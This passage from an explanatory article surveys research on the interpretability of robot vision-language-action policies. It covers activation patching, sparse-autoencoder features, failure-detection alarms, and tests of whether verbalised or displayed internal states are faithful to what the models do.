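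The team then looked at how the intended movement develops inside the network. The last layer of an action expert passes through a readout that turns activations into movement. Jiang and colleagues applied the same readout to every earlier layer, at every round of denoising, which gives a rough idea of the movement the network would produce if it stopped there. They compared each estimate with the one under the original instruction:

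D = (1/d) ‖â_new − â_original‖²

Here â is the estimated movement and d is the number of values in it. Both estimates used the same pictures and starting noise. In all four models, a noun for something absent from the scene generally changed the estimate least, the name of another visible object changed it more, and a random sentence changed it most. This shows sensitivity to wording inside the network, but D measures only how far the movement shifted, not whether it shifted towards the milk. The analysis used only one successful rollout per model.

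To examine why the instruction has so little effect, Jiang and colleagues estimated how much of what the action expert receives through attention comes from the instruction tokens. For π0.5, the share was 26% to 28% on the LIBERO tasks, about 2% on the two-armed benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, and 10% on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7, it was 18% to 23% on LIBERO, 12% on RoboTwin 2.0, and 13.5% on the real robot. They call this a weak contribution, but a quarter is not obviously small for a ten-word sentence when there are far more image patches. The measure also misses any influence the instruction has through the image tokens.

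There is good evidence for such a detour in π0.5. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens and counted successes over 200 episodes per group of tasks. The LIBERO-Goal tasks are the most informative because the image alone does not determine which task the robot should do.

| What the researchers blocked in π0.5 | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-10 (long tasks) |
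|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| Action tokens drawing on the instruction | 96.5% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
| Images and instruction drawing on each other | 11.5% | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| Both | 10.5% | 46.0% | 71.5% |

On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5's action tokens did not need access to the instruction as long as the image tokens had access to it earlier. The instruction apparently changes how the network represents the image, and the action expert uses that representation. This result suggests that language has an indirect role in π0.5, whereas Shi and colleagues conclude that its role is limited. In OpenVLA, by contrast, hiding the instruction from the action tokens reduced success to zero in every case.

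The last column shows a problem with the method. On the long tasks, blocking both routes did much less damage than blocking one of them, which would not happen if each block only removed information. Some of the damage must come from feeding the network combinations of activations that did not occur in training.

### When the words do decide

The same π0.5 architecture follows its instruction in some scenes and ignores it in others. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that with an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of episodes on LIBERO-Object and 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal, compared with more than 90% on both with the correct instruction. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96% of episodes on LIBERO-Object but only 12% on LIBERO-Goal. Each LIBERO-Object scene came with one task in training, so a policy can identify the task from the image alone. On LIBERO-Goal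 it can't, so it had to learn to use the instruction. The earlier edit to layer 2 of π0.5's backbone showed that a direction in the activations can select the task on LIBERO-Goal.

A robot can need an instruction without following it. SmolVLA failed in all 500 LIBERO-Object episodes without an instruction, although the image revealed the task just as much.

Jiang and colleagues found traces of this training inside π0.5. Before fine-tuning, the activations for the instruction tokens grouped by the object named. Afterwards, in the middle layers, they grouped by scene. The team split the activations into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation the scene explained beyond what the named object explained, and the reverse. After fine-tuning, the scene's share rose and the object's share fell for all 12 components at every layer analysed from the second onwards, though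 a probe could still find the object's name. The team cautions that this shift accompanies the failure and may not cause it.

### Tracing an instruction by patching

Patching is a more direct way to find where a word affects the movement. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied it to the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Activation patching is a single-call relative of activation injection. With an instruction that mentions the left plate, it works like this:

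1. Run the network on the correct instruction and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted instruction, with "right" in place of "left", and measure the error M against the demonstrated movement.
3. Run the corrupted version again, but paste in the stored activations at one layer, and measure the error again.

The effect of layer ℓ is

AcP(ℓ) = M(with the correct activations at ℓ) − M(corrupted)

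If the error is 0.30 with the corrupted instruction and 0.10 after the paste, the effect is −0.20, so that layer carries much of the word's influence on the error.

Every layer and position needs its own run, which is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients:

AP(ℓ) ≈ (a_correct − a_corrupted) · ∇M

The gradient ∇M gives the rate at which the error changes as each activation changes. Multiplying it by the actual difference in activations assumes that this rate stays constant over the whole difference, which is reasonable for small differences but may fail for large ones.

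Wulff and Cangelosi corrupted the instructions for 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO-10 in five ways: synonyms, broader terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions, names of absent objects, and an empty instruction. Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T it mattered about as much as a synonym. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues, who found that π0.5 still succeeded in 94.2% of the long LIBERO tasks when the instruction contained random nouns.

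Attribution patching, the shortcut, worked for only one of the models. Its estimates correlated with the results of full patching at 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5. With reversed directions, it estimated almost no effect at four of π0.5's layers, while full patching found that the correct activations lowered the error by 0.05 to 0.35. A layer-by-layer map of π0.5 made with attribution patching alone would therefore be unreliable, although both methods pointed to the early layers.

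In GR00T, reversed directions had some of the largest effects on the action, even though they barely changed how similar the activations for different inputs were to one another. Conversely, information can be perfectly readable from the activations and have no effect on behaviour.

All these errors are distances from the original demonstration, so a robot that understood "right" and went right would score as badly as one that the word had confused. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that their results show where language influences the action, not whether the model interprets it correctly. The choice of measure also explains most of the apparent disagreement with *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, which found that vision dominates. That study counted completed tasks, and a word can shift a single movement without changing which task the robot completes.

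This gap also appears outside robotics. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) found that parts of a correct solution could be read from vision-language models before they answered, and warns that a probe can exploit information the model fails to use. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents moving through a simple grid world. Their decisiveness about the next action was highly readable from one set of activations, but editing those activations did not reliably steer the agents, whereas changing their written reasoning did.

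### A monitor that reads "person present"

A probe that detects a human hand near the plate with 99% accuracy does not show that the robot will act safely around people. The backbone of a VLA learned from ordinary images before it controlled an arm, so hands are probably readable from its activations even if the robot does not respond to them. If no demonstration showed an arm stopping for a hand, nothing in training taught the policy to connect seeing a hand with stopping.

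A robot can hold information about its instructions without acting on it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that probes could tell different kinds of instruction apart with over 99% accuracy, yet when π0.5 was told *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 episodes.

An engineer would have to run the same scene with and without the hand, using the same starting noise, and compare the movements to show that the hand affects the policy at all. Showing that the hand determines the behaviour would require the arm to stop or go around the hand wherever someone put it, including in the arm's usual path. A swerve in one scene would not be enough, since a random sentence also changes the movement.

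The probe can still be useful as a sensor. If engineers connect it to an emergency stop, its reading can halt the arm even though the policy does not use that information. The probe then has to meet the standard for any safety sensor, including on unfamiliar people and in bad light. A probe meant to predict the robot's next move should be trained on trials where the arm went for an object other than the one named, with the object it went for as the label.

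## Finding named concepts inside a robot's network

A probe finds only what an engineer has decided to look for. Someone who trains a probe to detect a hand near the plate learns nothing about what else the network computes. Some researchers therefore first split a robot's activations into parts without using labels, then try to work out what each part means.

### Why single activations are hard to read

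A single activation in a robot's network rarely corresponds to a single concept, such as the gripper being near the bowl or being about to close. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to superposition, in which a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has activations, so each activation mixes parts of many quantities.

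Suppose a layer has two activations and has to represent three facts. It could give each fact its own direction:

- gripper near the bowl: (1, 0)
- gripper closing: (−0.5, 0.87)
- arm going down: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first activation is −0.5 both when the gripper is closing and when the arm is going down, so no single name fits it. The two activations together identify which fact is true, as long as only one is. If all three are true, their directions cancel to (0, 0). Superposition therefore works only when few of the facts are true at once.

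A sparse autoencoder uses this property to recover the directions. It is a small extra network that researchers train on recorded activations, while the robot's own network stays as it is. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a list of feature strengths f, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. If every direction has length 1, training minimises

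L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for each active feature, and λ sets how much it adds. For the activations (−0.5, 0.87), the accurate description with the lowest penalty is the single feature "closing" at strength 1.

For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues expanded 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, with about 50 active at any one token. On one group of tasks, the reconstruction missed about a fifth of the variation in the activations, so no feature describes what lies in that fifth. Other teams drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features, with k usually between 64 and 100.

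### What a name establishes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a feature as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on it. A direction from a sparse autoencoder may have neither property. Researchers have to establish each property separately, by naming the feature and by intervening on it.

The usual way to name a feature is to look at the moments when it is strongest and write down what they have in common. Ahmed and colleagues object that nobody tests such a name on other episodes. Their method, MIND, starts from a fixed list of concepts. Some describe states, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe decisions, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels every frame with the concepts that are true in it. For each feature and concept, MIND computes

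precision = moments when the feature is on and the concept is true / moments when the feature is on

recall = moments when the feature is on and the concept is true / moments when the concept is true

A concept qualifies as a feature's name if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature has been active at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, MIND uses the one with the highest recall. It also tries several thresholds for counting a feature as active, because weak activity tends to be spread over many unrelated moments.

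The name then has to pass the same test on held-out episodes. The feature must be active in at least five of them, with no more than half of its activity in any one. For OpenVLA, the researchers chose the names on nine tasks in each group, using twelve starting layouts per task. They tested the names on eight other layouts and on a tenth task that they had not used to train the autoencoder or choose names.

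Names from OpenVLA's autoencoder passed this test. Single activations, random directions and the features of an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no names. On π0.5 in simulation, the autoencoders gave names for 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for single activations. On a physical robot, the autoencoders did worse than single activations in one place, the action expert's first round of denoising, where their features had no valid names and single activations had names for four concepts on each of two tasks.

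Passing this test shows only that the named concept is true when the feature is on. To find out whether the feature also affects the robot's actions, researchers clamp it, holding it at a high value while the robot runs. If clamping "arm going down next" sends the arm down, and clamping an unrelated feature equally strongly does not, the feature has an effect that fits its name.

### Memorised features and general ones

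Researchers study these features in large part to find out whether a robot model has learned anything reusable. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into general features, which respond to the same sort of event, such as a grasp, in many episodes, and memorised features, which respond to one episode, one scene or a narrow variant of a task.

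They labelled 30 features by hand, half of each kind, and trained a classifier to sort the rest by four statistics: the share of episodes in which a feature comes on, how often it switches on per episode, how strong it gets, and how long it stays on. They trained one classifier for LIBERO and another for DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots in many places.

| Model and data | Active features | General | Memorised |
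|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 backbone, LIBERO (40 tasks) | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5 backbone, DROID (1,545 tasks) | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal (10 tasks) | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

The share of general features rises with the variety of the data, which fits the evidence that narrow training produces stored movements. But the percentages don't measure how much a policy relies on memory. The four general features that Swann and colleagues describe in most detail for LIBERO each activated in more than 99% of episodes, so a few such features may matter more than thousands that activate once.

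Swann and colleagues also think their classifier misses general features. One feature in the DROID model activated when the robot grasped a lid, regardless of the lid's material or the scene. It was active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instruction contained the word "lid". The classifier still labelled it memorised, because lids are rare in the data and the feature stayed active throughout the episode.

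Ahmed and colleagues object instead to how Swann and colleagues trained their autoencoders and named the features. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens at each time step before training, and had people choose the names. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these choices explain why so few general features were found, and that an autoencoder trained on each token separately, with names chosen by a fixed rule, finds many.

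There were reasons for averaging the tokens in each time step. A time step is the natural unit of a robot's behaviour, about 768 of its tokens are image patches that mean little individually, and storing every token for one layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes. Swann and colleagues also tried keeping the word tokens separate and using one averaged token per camera. This version had fewer than ten general features per layer, and many of those responded most to words such as "the" and "and". That result weakens the objection somewhat, although the image patches were still averaged.

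The two teams also count different things. In OpenVLA, at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features in any group of tasks had names that held on new layouts. That is about 0.4%, roughly the same share that Swann and colleagues classed as general. A feature that MIND did not name may still be general, so 0.4% is a lower limit, but it hardly shows that general features are common. The named share was larger on π0.5, where MIND's failure alarm used 4,425 named features, though these covered only 31 concepts. The test was also narrower, with new layouts of four known tasks and no new task.

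MIND's ablations do not apply the same naming rule to an autoencoder trained on averaged activations, a comparison that would settle the matter. Until someone runs it, the evidence supports only the conclusion that robot models contain some features that keep their meaning in new scenes, and that more careful naming makes these features easier to find.

### What averaging can destroy

In a related experiment on π0.5's action expert, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* averaged the activations over the 50 action tokens, rebuilt the average with an autoencoder and put the result back into the running network. Success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the autoencoder accounted for more than 95% of the variation. The paper attributes the drop to averaging, which it says removes the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

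The effect depends on the model. The table shows success rates, in percent, when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations.

| Model | Each token separately | Averaged over action tokens |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81 | 3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80 | 7 |
| X-VLA | 51 | 80 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80 | 83 |
| SmolVLA | 67 | 66 |

Even OpenVLA-OFT no longer collapsed when the team used the reconstruction to correct the original activations instead of replacing them. The autoencoder's average had left out something the arm needed, and the correction kept it.

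This is weaker evidence against Swann and colleagues than it may seem, because their main features come from the backbone, where most tokens are image patches, and they tested each feature by adding its direction to the activations without replacing anything. The result does show that a good reconstruction score is little evidence that an autoencoder has kept the details that control movement.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result without any averaging. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder captured 99.9% of the variation, yet the robot failed every task when the reconstruction replaced the activations. With the same replacement, π0.5 kept at least 95% success at every layer tested. OpenVLA picks each of the seven numbers in a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it pick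 the wrong one. Failed attempts typically ended with the arm almost stopped, after which the picture and the output both stayed the same.

### Starting from events in the movement

Jin and colleagues introduced another way to decide which features deserve attention. Instead of asking what a feature seems to respond to, they first find the important moments in the robot's movement and then look for features that change at those moments:

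1. Software reduces the gripper's path to the fewest points that still reproduce it within a set error when joined by straight lines. These points tend to mark turns, grasps and releases.
2. It groups similar points from different attempts at the same task, using the camera picture, the state of the robot and how far the attempt has progressed.
3. It scores every feature by how closely its activity around these moments resembles a brief pulse, a step up or a step down.
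4. The researchers weaken, remove or amplify the top-scoring features while the robot runs.

In the last step they change only the chosen features and leave the rest of the activations intact:

h′ = h + (α − 1) Σ z_i d_i

Here h is the original list of activations, z_i is the current strength of a chosen feature, and d_i is its direction. Setting α to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 1 leaves the activations unchanged.

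On OpenVLA, editing features chosen this way reduced success more than editing features chosen by their average activity or at random. On π0.5, editing single features in the backbone had hardly any effect, while editing almost any selection of highly scored features in the action expert made it fail. Because so many different edits cause this failure, it is poor evidence that any particular feature has been named correctly.

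The method depends on the gripper's path, so it misses events that don't change that path. For example, if the bowl slips out of the fingers but the arm keeps moving along the same path, the method doesn't mark a point there.

### Clamping a feature while the robot runs

Swann and colleagues tested two general features of π0.5 by adding their directions to the activations. The first was normally active when the gripper was lined up above an object. Turning it up made the arm go to the object and hover over it without picking it up. The second was normally active while the robot carried something to its destination. Turning it up made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where in one case it pushed the basket aside. Both effects appeared in all three tasks they tried. Many other features with clear patterns of activity had little or no predictable effect.

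Ahmed and colleagues measured the effect of clamping more systematically. They held one OpenVLA feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value and measured the share of steps in which the arm moved in the direction matching the feature's name. In 12 of 14 cases, that share rose from between 0% and 25% to between 92% and 100%. In the other two, both for moving down, it rose from 34% to 68% and from 35% to 54%. The share barely changed when they used random directions or clamped unrelated features to the same multiple.

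These effects are strong for features found without labels, and about as large as those of directions that the team fitted to labelled data. But the 14 cases cover only seven movements, because most of the movements recur in more than one group of tasks. The team clamped the best-matching feature where no name had passed the held-out test. They did not clamp any state features, so nobody has shown that features such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper near the bowl" affect OpenVLA's actions.

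On π0.5, clamping had the opposite of the intended effect. Normally 36% of steps went in the positive x direction, one of the robot's horizontal axes. Clamping the feature named for that direction lowered the share to 6%, while clamping random features gave 48%. Clamping a feature labelled for movement the opposite way raised it to 100%, although that label was right at most 37% of the time for features of this kind, far too imprecise to count as a name. Probes trained on labels had the same reversed effect, so the autoencoder did not cause the reversal. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that it comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions.

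The denoising in π0.5 suggests a possible cause. If A_τ is the half-finished movement and A the finished one, the action expert's correct output is

A − ε = (A − A_τ) / (1 − τ)

For a given A, the further the half-finished movement already goes in the positive direction, the smaller the correction in that direction should be. If the feature tracks the half-finished movement, forcing it up would make the network correct in the negative direction. This is plausible because, in Ahmed and colleagues' measurements on a physical robot, 57% to 59% of the variation in the action expert's activations tracked the movement it was generating in the last round of denoising.

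Whatever the cause, an engineer who turned up the feature named "left" to make π0.5 move left would have sent it right, even though the feature was well named.

Removing a feature can also give misleading results. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that turning off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task pairs tested, depending on the model. Several features may represent the same concept, so the others suffice when one is turned off.

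### An alarm that names what went wrong

MIND uses named features mainly to explain failures. Suppose the arm closes its gripper too soon while descending towards the black bowl. A camera would show that the fingers closed on air, but not whether the policy's estimate of the bowl's position was wrong or it started closing the gripper before the gripper was in place.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate their answer with an invented network that has six named features. At one moment during the descent, their strengths are as follows:

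| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | 0 |
| Bowl lifted | 0 |
| Arm going down next | 0.5 |

The concept "closing next" is on while "near the bowl" is off. If the policy had misjudged the bowl's position, "near the bowl" would probably have turned on too early. MIND therefore reports an early decision to close rather than a misjudged position.

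In a real policy, MIND tracks five numbers for each named feature: whether it is on now, the share of recent time it has been on (over three windows of different lengths), and how often it switches on and off. An alarm adds these numbers up with learned weights. Because the score is a plain sum, each number's contribution to it is exact:

contribution = weight × (current value − usual value in successful attempts)

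If the concept "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and has normally been on for 40% of the last 64 frames by this stage, but has not been on at all this time, it adds −3 × (0 − 0.4) = 1.2 to the alarm score. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row, and a language model turns the largest contributions into a short note.

The diagnosis in the toy example relies on a feature being off, which is where MIND's naming rule is weakest. The rule can name a feature after a concept with a recall of 0.05, meaning the feature is off 95% of the time when the concept is true. One such feature being off would therefore be almost no evidence that the policy had failed to register the bowl as near. The inference is safer when many features share the concept and all of them are off.

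MIND detects failures about as well as an alarm that uses all the raw activations. Ahmed and colleagues compared the two by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On π0.5 in simulation, with 77 failures and 88 successes, MIND reached 0.991 and the raw-activation alarm 0.988, which is a tie. MIND raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts (roughly three attempts), compared with 6% (roughly five) for the raw-activation alarm. It caught 99% of failures, compared with 95%, and its median delay after the start of a failure was 10 steps, compared with 25.

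So the named features lose little of the information that predicts failure, and an engineer can inspect concepts along with the score. However, the 0.991 figure comes from a version of the alarm built on decision trees, and the score divides exactly into contributions only when it is a plain sum.

The explanations were much less accurate than the alarms. For OpenVLA, the note gave the right category of failure in 15 of 48 cases, and a simple mechanical rule applied to the same record of features was right in 16. Between 85% and 89% of the language model's answers about grasping, holding and placing matched the record, so the record itself seems to lack the information needed to tell the failures apart.

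A feature that raised the alarm score did not necessarily cause the failure, since it may only have reacted to something that had already gone wrong. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) argues that knowing which concepts a policy encodes is not enough to find the cause of a particular incident. Tests that change one component and measure only the immediate effect can miss the real cause, because a backup may take over. To show that "closing next" caused the early grasp, an engineer would have to replay the same attempt with that feature suppressed, along with any others that could trigger the grasp, and see whether the gripper still closed too soon.

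### Trials on a physical robot

Ahmed and colleagues also ran MIND on a Franka arm with a five-fingered hand, controlled by π0.5. In one task, the robot had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and it failed 11 of 19 times. In the other, it had to stack two cups inside a third, and it failed 14 of 22 times.

MIND's standard alarm had an AUROC of 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups, compared with 0.74 and 0.61 for the raw activations. With so few attempts, all four results are compatible with chance. The researchers had specified several other versions in advance, and the best one on the stove task reached 0.84. It caught 8 of the 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm in eight successes. Because they picked this version after seeing the scores, 0.84 is probably too high.

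The team attributes the drop to the short recordings. The operator stopped the robot about two seconds after something went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with about 65% in the OpenVLA simulations. The alarm for OpenVLA still worked well when the team cut its data to the same number of attempts, so smaller samples alone did not explain the drop.

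On the stove task, the note was right about the failure in three of the eight cases that the team could check. It often described a lid the robot had never grasped as grasped but not placed, because features for holding the lid activated briefly while the hand was empty. Those features had passed the naming test, which allows one false activation in ten.

### Concepts that are not on the list

MIND can identify only concepts that somebody has listed and that software can label. Its lists cover the gripper, contact with objects, the phase of the task and the direction of movement. If the arm avoids a glass, or speeds up because a person is watching, MIND has no name for the feature involved. The event-based method needs no list, but it depends on visible changes in the gripper's path. People who name features by hand can notice something unexpected, but only in the few features they have time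 to examine.

Researchers can also sort features by outcome. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained on 500 rollouts to look for single features associated with success or failure. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar search for one class of failure and also records which part of the scene each feature responds to. A feature that accompanies failure can serve as a warning, but an engineer still has to find out what it represents.

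The data also limit how precisely a feature can be named. If the bowl is always beside the plate in the data, "near the bowl" and "near the plate" are true at almost the same moments, so precision and recall cannot distinguish them. All 14 cup failures in the physical trials came from one arrangement of the cups, so a feature that detects that arrangement could be mistaken for one that detects failure.

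For an overseer, the most serious gap is in the time span these concepts cover. MIND's decision concepts concern the movements in the current chunk, and its concepts for the physical arm's motion reach half a second ahead. Swann and colleagues found a feature in π0.5 that activates as the arm nears the final placement, and more strongly for the second of two objects than for the first. They interpret it as a sign that the whole task is nearly complete, which makes it a marker of progress. It was not one of the two features they tested in detail by steering.

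In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) looked for predictive features, which they defined as features that, across many episodes, resembled later activations or helped to forecast the next movements. Of the seven policies they compared, LingBot-VA, which generates future frames before it acts, had the clearest predictive structure. World-action models that predict the future only during training had compressed this information into a policy more like an ordinary VLA. A model trained to generate the next frames has to represent them somewhere, but the future it predicts is not necessarily its goal.

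The closest thing to a feature for a goal is one that selects an object. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that Swann and colleagues have also used features to steer which object a physical π0.5 arm chose when it had no instruction. That steering only changed the target of one short task. To establish a feature for a longer aim, such as clearing the whole table, researchers would have to find one that stays active through every grasp, clamp it, and then move the objects. If the arm changed its movements and still cleared the table, but stopped clearing it when they suppressed the feature, they would have good evidence that the feature represented the aim. None of these studies has demonstrated such a feature.

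## Translating a robot's internal state into words or pictures

A named feature gives an engineer a label and a strength, such as "gripper closing next, 1.2". A translation turns the robot's internal state into a sentence or picture for people. For the black bowl, the translation might be "reaching for the left side of the rim", or an image of the gripper on that rim, generated from the activations before the arm gets there.

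Reasoning that the robot itself uses is easy to mistake for a translation, and it may or may not be faithful. In *GridDriver* (2026), the text of a driving model's explanation feeds into its planner. Replacing that text with generic text lengthened the planned path over the next three seconds by an average of 0.96 metres when the car was stopped and 0.07 metres when it was moving. A translation need not affect the plan, because the robot can move without it.

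A description can also be an outside model's guess. A vision-language model can write "the robot is reaching for the bowl" from camera images of the arm, without access to the robot's activations. Foutter and colleagues used such a model to write reasons for recorded drives. They gave it a camera image with the car's path for the next six seconds drawn in red, the same path seen from above, and a chart of the car's speed. Some of its answers had to rely on the scene alone and could not mention the red line. Because the annotating model was shown what the car was about to do, its reasons were likely to fit the driving whether or not they matched anything in the driving model.

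An outside model can also describe the road correctly without explaining why the car acts as it does. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) examines whether facts stated by a vision-language model, such as the state of a traffic light, influence a driving planner. It adds a separate check that removes or shortens planned paths that conflict with those facts. One of the check's rules, a limit based on the free distance ahead, helped mainly in scenes where the planner was already failing and did harm in other scenes.

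### How to test a translation

Write h for the robot's internal state and T(h) for the translation.

To be accurate, T(h) should match what h represents, even where the robot is wrong about the world. If the policy has mistaken the plate for the bowl, an accurate translation puts the bowl where the plate is. A researcher who graded this translation against the camera picture would wrongly mark it as an error. So the test needs cases where researchers know about the robot's mistake some other way, for instance because the arm went to the plate instead of the bowl.

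A dependence test checks whether a translation is based on the robot's internal state, h. A researcher replaces h with h′, a state recorded in another episode, and keeps everything else the same. The translation should change to fit h′. If it still describes the table in front of the camera, the translator is getting its information from somewhere else, perhaps from general patterns in how robots behave. A stricter version also requires the arm's movement to change with the text, because a translation can include information that the arm doesn't use.

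*Prediction.* People who see the translation should predict the robot's next action better than people who see only the same footage:

gain = share of correct predictions with T(h) − share without it

A translation can pass one of these tests and fail another. "There is a table" may be accurate and depend on h, but it doesn't help anyone predict anything. An outside model given thousands of rollouts might produce descriptions that help people a great deal, but they can't depend on h because the model has no access to it. MIND's written failure reports fell short on accuracy even though the underlying alarm worked well.

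### Six latent tokens and a verbaliser

*Fast-ThinkAct*, published in January 2026 by Huang, Man and colleagues at Nvidia, is the most direct attempt to put a robot's latent reasoning into words. Earlier robot models of this type wrote about 250 tokens of reasoning before acting. Fast-ThinkAct computes six lists of numbers instead, and its delay is 89.3% shorter than that of a larger predecessor that writes out its reasoning. A separate small language model, the verbaliser, can turn the six lists into text.

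Training involves three networks. The *teacher* reasons in words, and the *student* is the model that will run on the robot. The *verbaliser* is a 0.6-billion-parameter network with extra layers that take the student's latent tokens as input.

1. The teacher writes five reasoning traces for the same case. A reward scores each one, partly by how well the planned path matches the right one. The software keeps the best trace, τ⁺, and the worst, τ⁻.
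2. The student processes the same case and computes its six latent tokens, z.
3. For the first 3,000 training steps, the verbaliser learns to reproduce τ⁺ from z.
4. For the last 1,500 steps the verbaliser is frozen. The student keeps learning, and has to produce latent tokens from which the frozen verbaliser finds τ⁺ more likely than τ⁻.

The loss in the last step is

L_verb = −log σ( β [ log( p(τ⁺|z) / p_ref(τ⁺) ) − log( p(τ⁻|z) / p_ref(τ⁻) ) ] )

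Here p is the probability that the verbaliser gives to a trace when it has z, p_ref is the probability without z, and β is 0.1. If z raises the log-probability of the good trace by 20 and that of the bad trace by 1, the bracket is 19, σ(1.9) is about 0.87, and the loss is about 0.14. The loss would be 0.69 if z raised both equally.

So the training pushes the latent tokens to carry information that separates good reasoning from bad, in a form this verbaliser can use. LaRA-VLA's latent states have no similar constraint by the end of their training. The constraint also seems to improve the student's reasoning. Without L_verb, its average score on three question-answering tests about robots and everyday scenes fell from 52.8 to 48.5.

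But the verbaliser is trained on the teacher's text, so it learns what another model would have written about the case, and the student may have reached the same answer in a different way. L_verb depends only on the comparison between two given traces, and does not score the text that the verbaliser writes when it runs freely. The verbaliser may also leave out a great deal of the information in z.

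Huang and colleagues give two texts about a video in which a robot picks up a glass. The teacher's text mentions a cluttered table and an arm that adjusts its position to avoid bumping into nearby items. The verbalised version is shorter and mentions only that the arm moves carefully, grips the glass and lifts it. They count this as an advantage because the text keeps to what the question needs. But an overseer worried about the other things on the table would want the omitted detail about avoiding them.

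The verbaliser's text is even less closely tied to the robot's movement. After the latent tokens, the student processes five *spatial tokens* and turns each into a point on the gripper's intended path through the image. The network that generates the action uses the internal state of these spatial tokens and never receives the verbaliser's text. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions, and add that this cannot affect the robot's actions. These errors therefore do not lower the robot's success rate, but an overseer also cannot rely on a failed action to reveal them.

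The five points drawn over the camera picture are probably a better guide to what the arm will do than the sentences, because they come from the same tokens that the action network uses. But the points don't show exactly what the action network uses, because it draws on earlier layers than the ones that produce them.

An engineer could easily run a dependence test here. They would paste in the six latent tokens from an episode in which the robot reached for a cup, leave the picture of the bowl in place, and record both the text and the arm's movement. If the text switched to the cup but the arm still went to the bowl, the verbaliser would be translating tokens that don't determine the action.

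Similar work on language models has gone further. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable, and that such tools were forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This kind of translation is likely to be harder for robots. Much of a language model's activity concerns things people have words for, but much of the activity in π0.5's action expert tracks the movement itself, which a sentence like "grasp the rim" can describe only roughly.

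### A car that displays the concepts it uses

Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional changed a driving model so that it has to make its decisions from named concepts. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) first described the system, called the Concept-Wrapper Network or CW-Net, in the preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. *Nature* published the work on 2 September 2026.

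CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing planner, the network that chooses the car's path. It uses the planner's internal summary of the scene to estimate how strongly each concept on a fixed list applies, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The planner's last stage uses these estimates to score possible paths, and a display shows the estimates to the person in the car. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that driving performance differed from the original planner's by less than 1%.

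The display therefore has an advantage over the verbaliser's text. If an engineer changed the value for "approaching stopped vehicle", the path scores could change too, so the display passes the dependence test largely by design. But it explains only the planner with CW-Net built in. The original planner may reach the same decisions in a different way.

In one incident on the road, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator guessed that the cone was the reason. The team removed the cone, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed that the concept for a stopped vehicle was active, although no vehicle was there. The display apparently matched the planner's internal state, which is what the accuracy test measures, even though it did not match the road.

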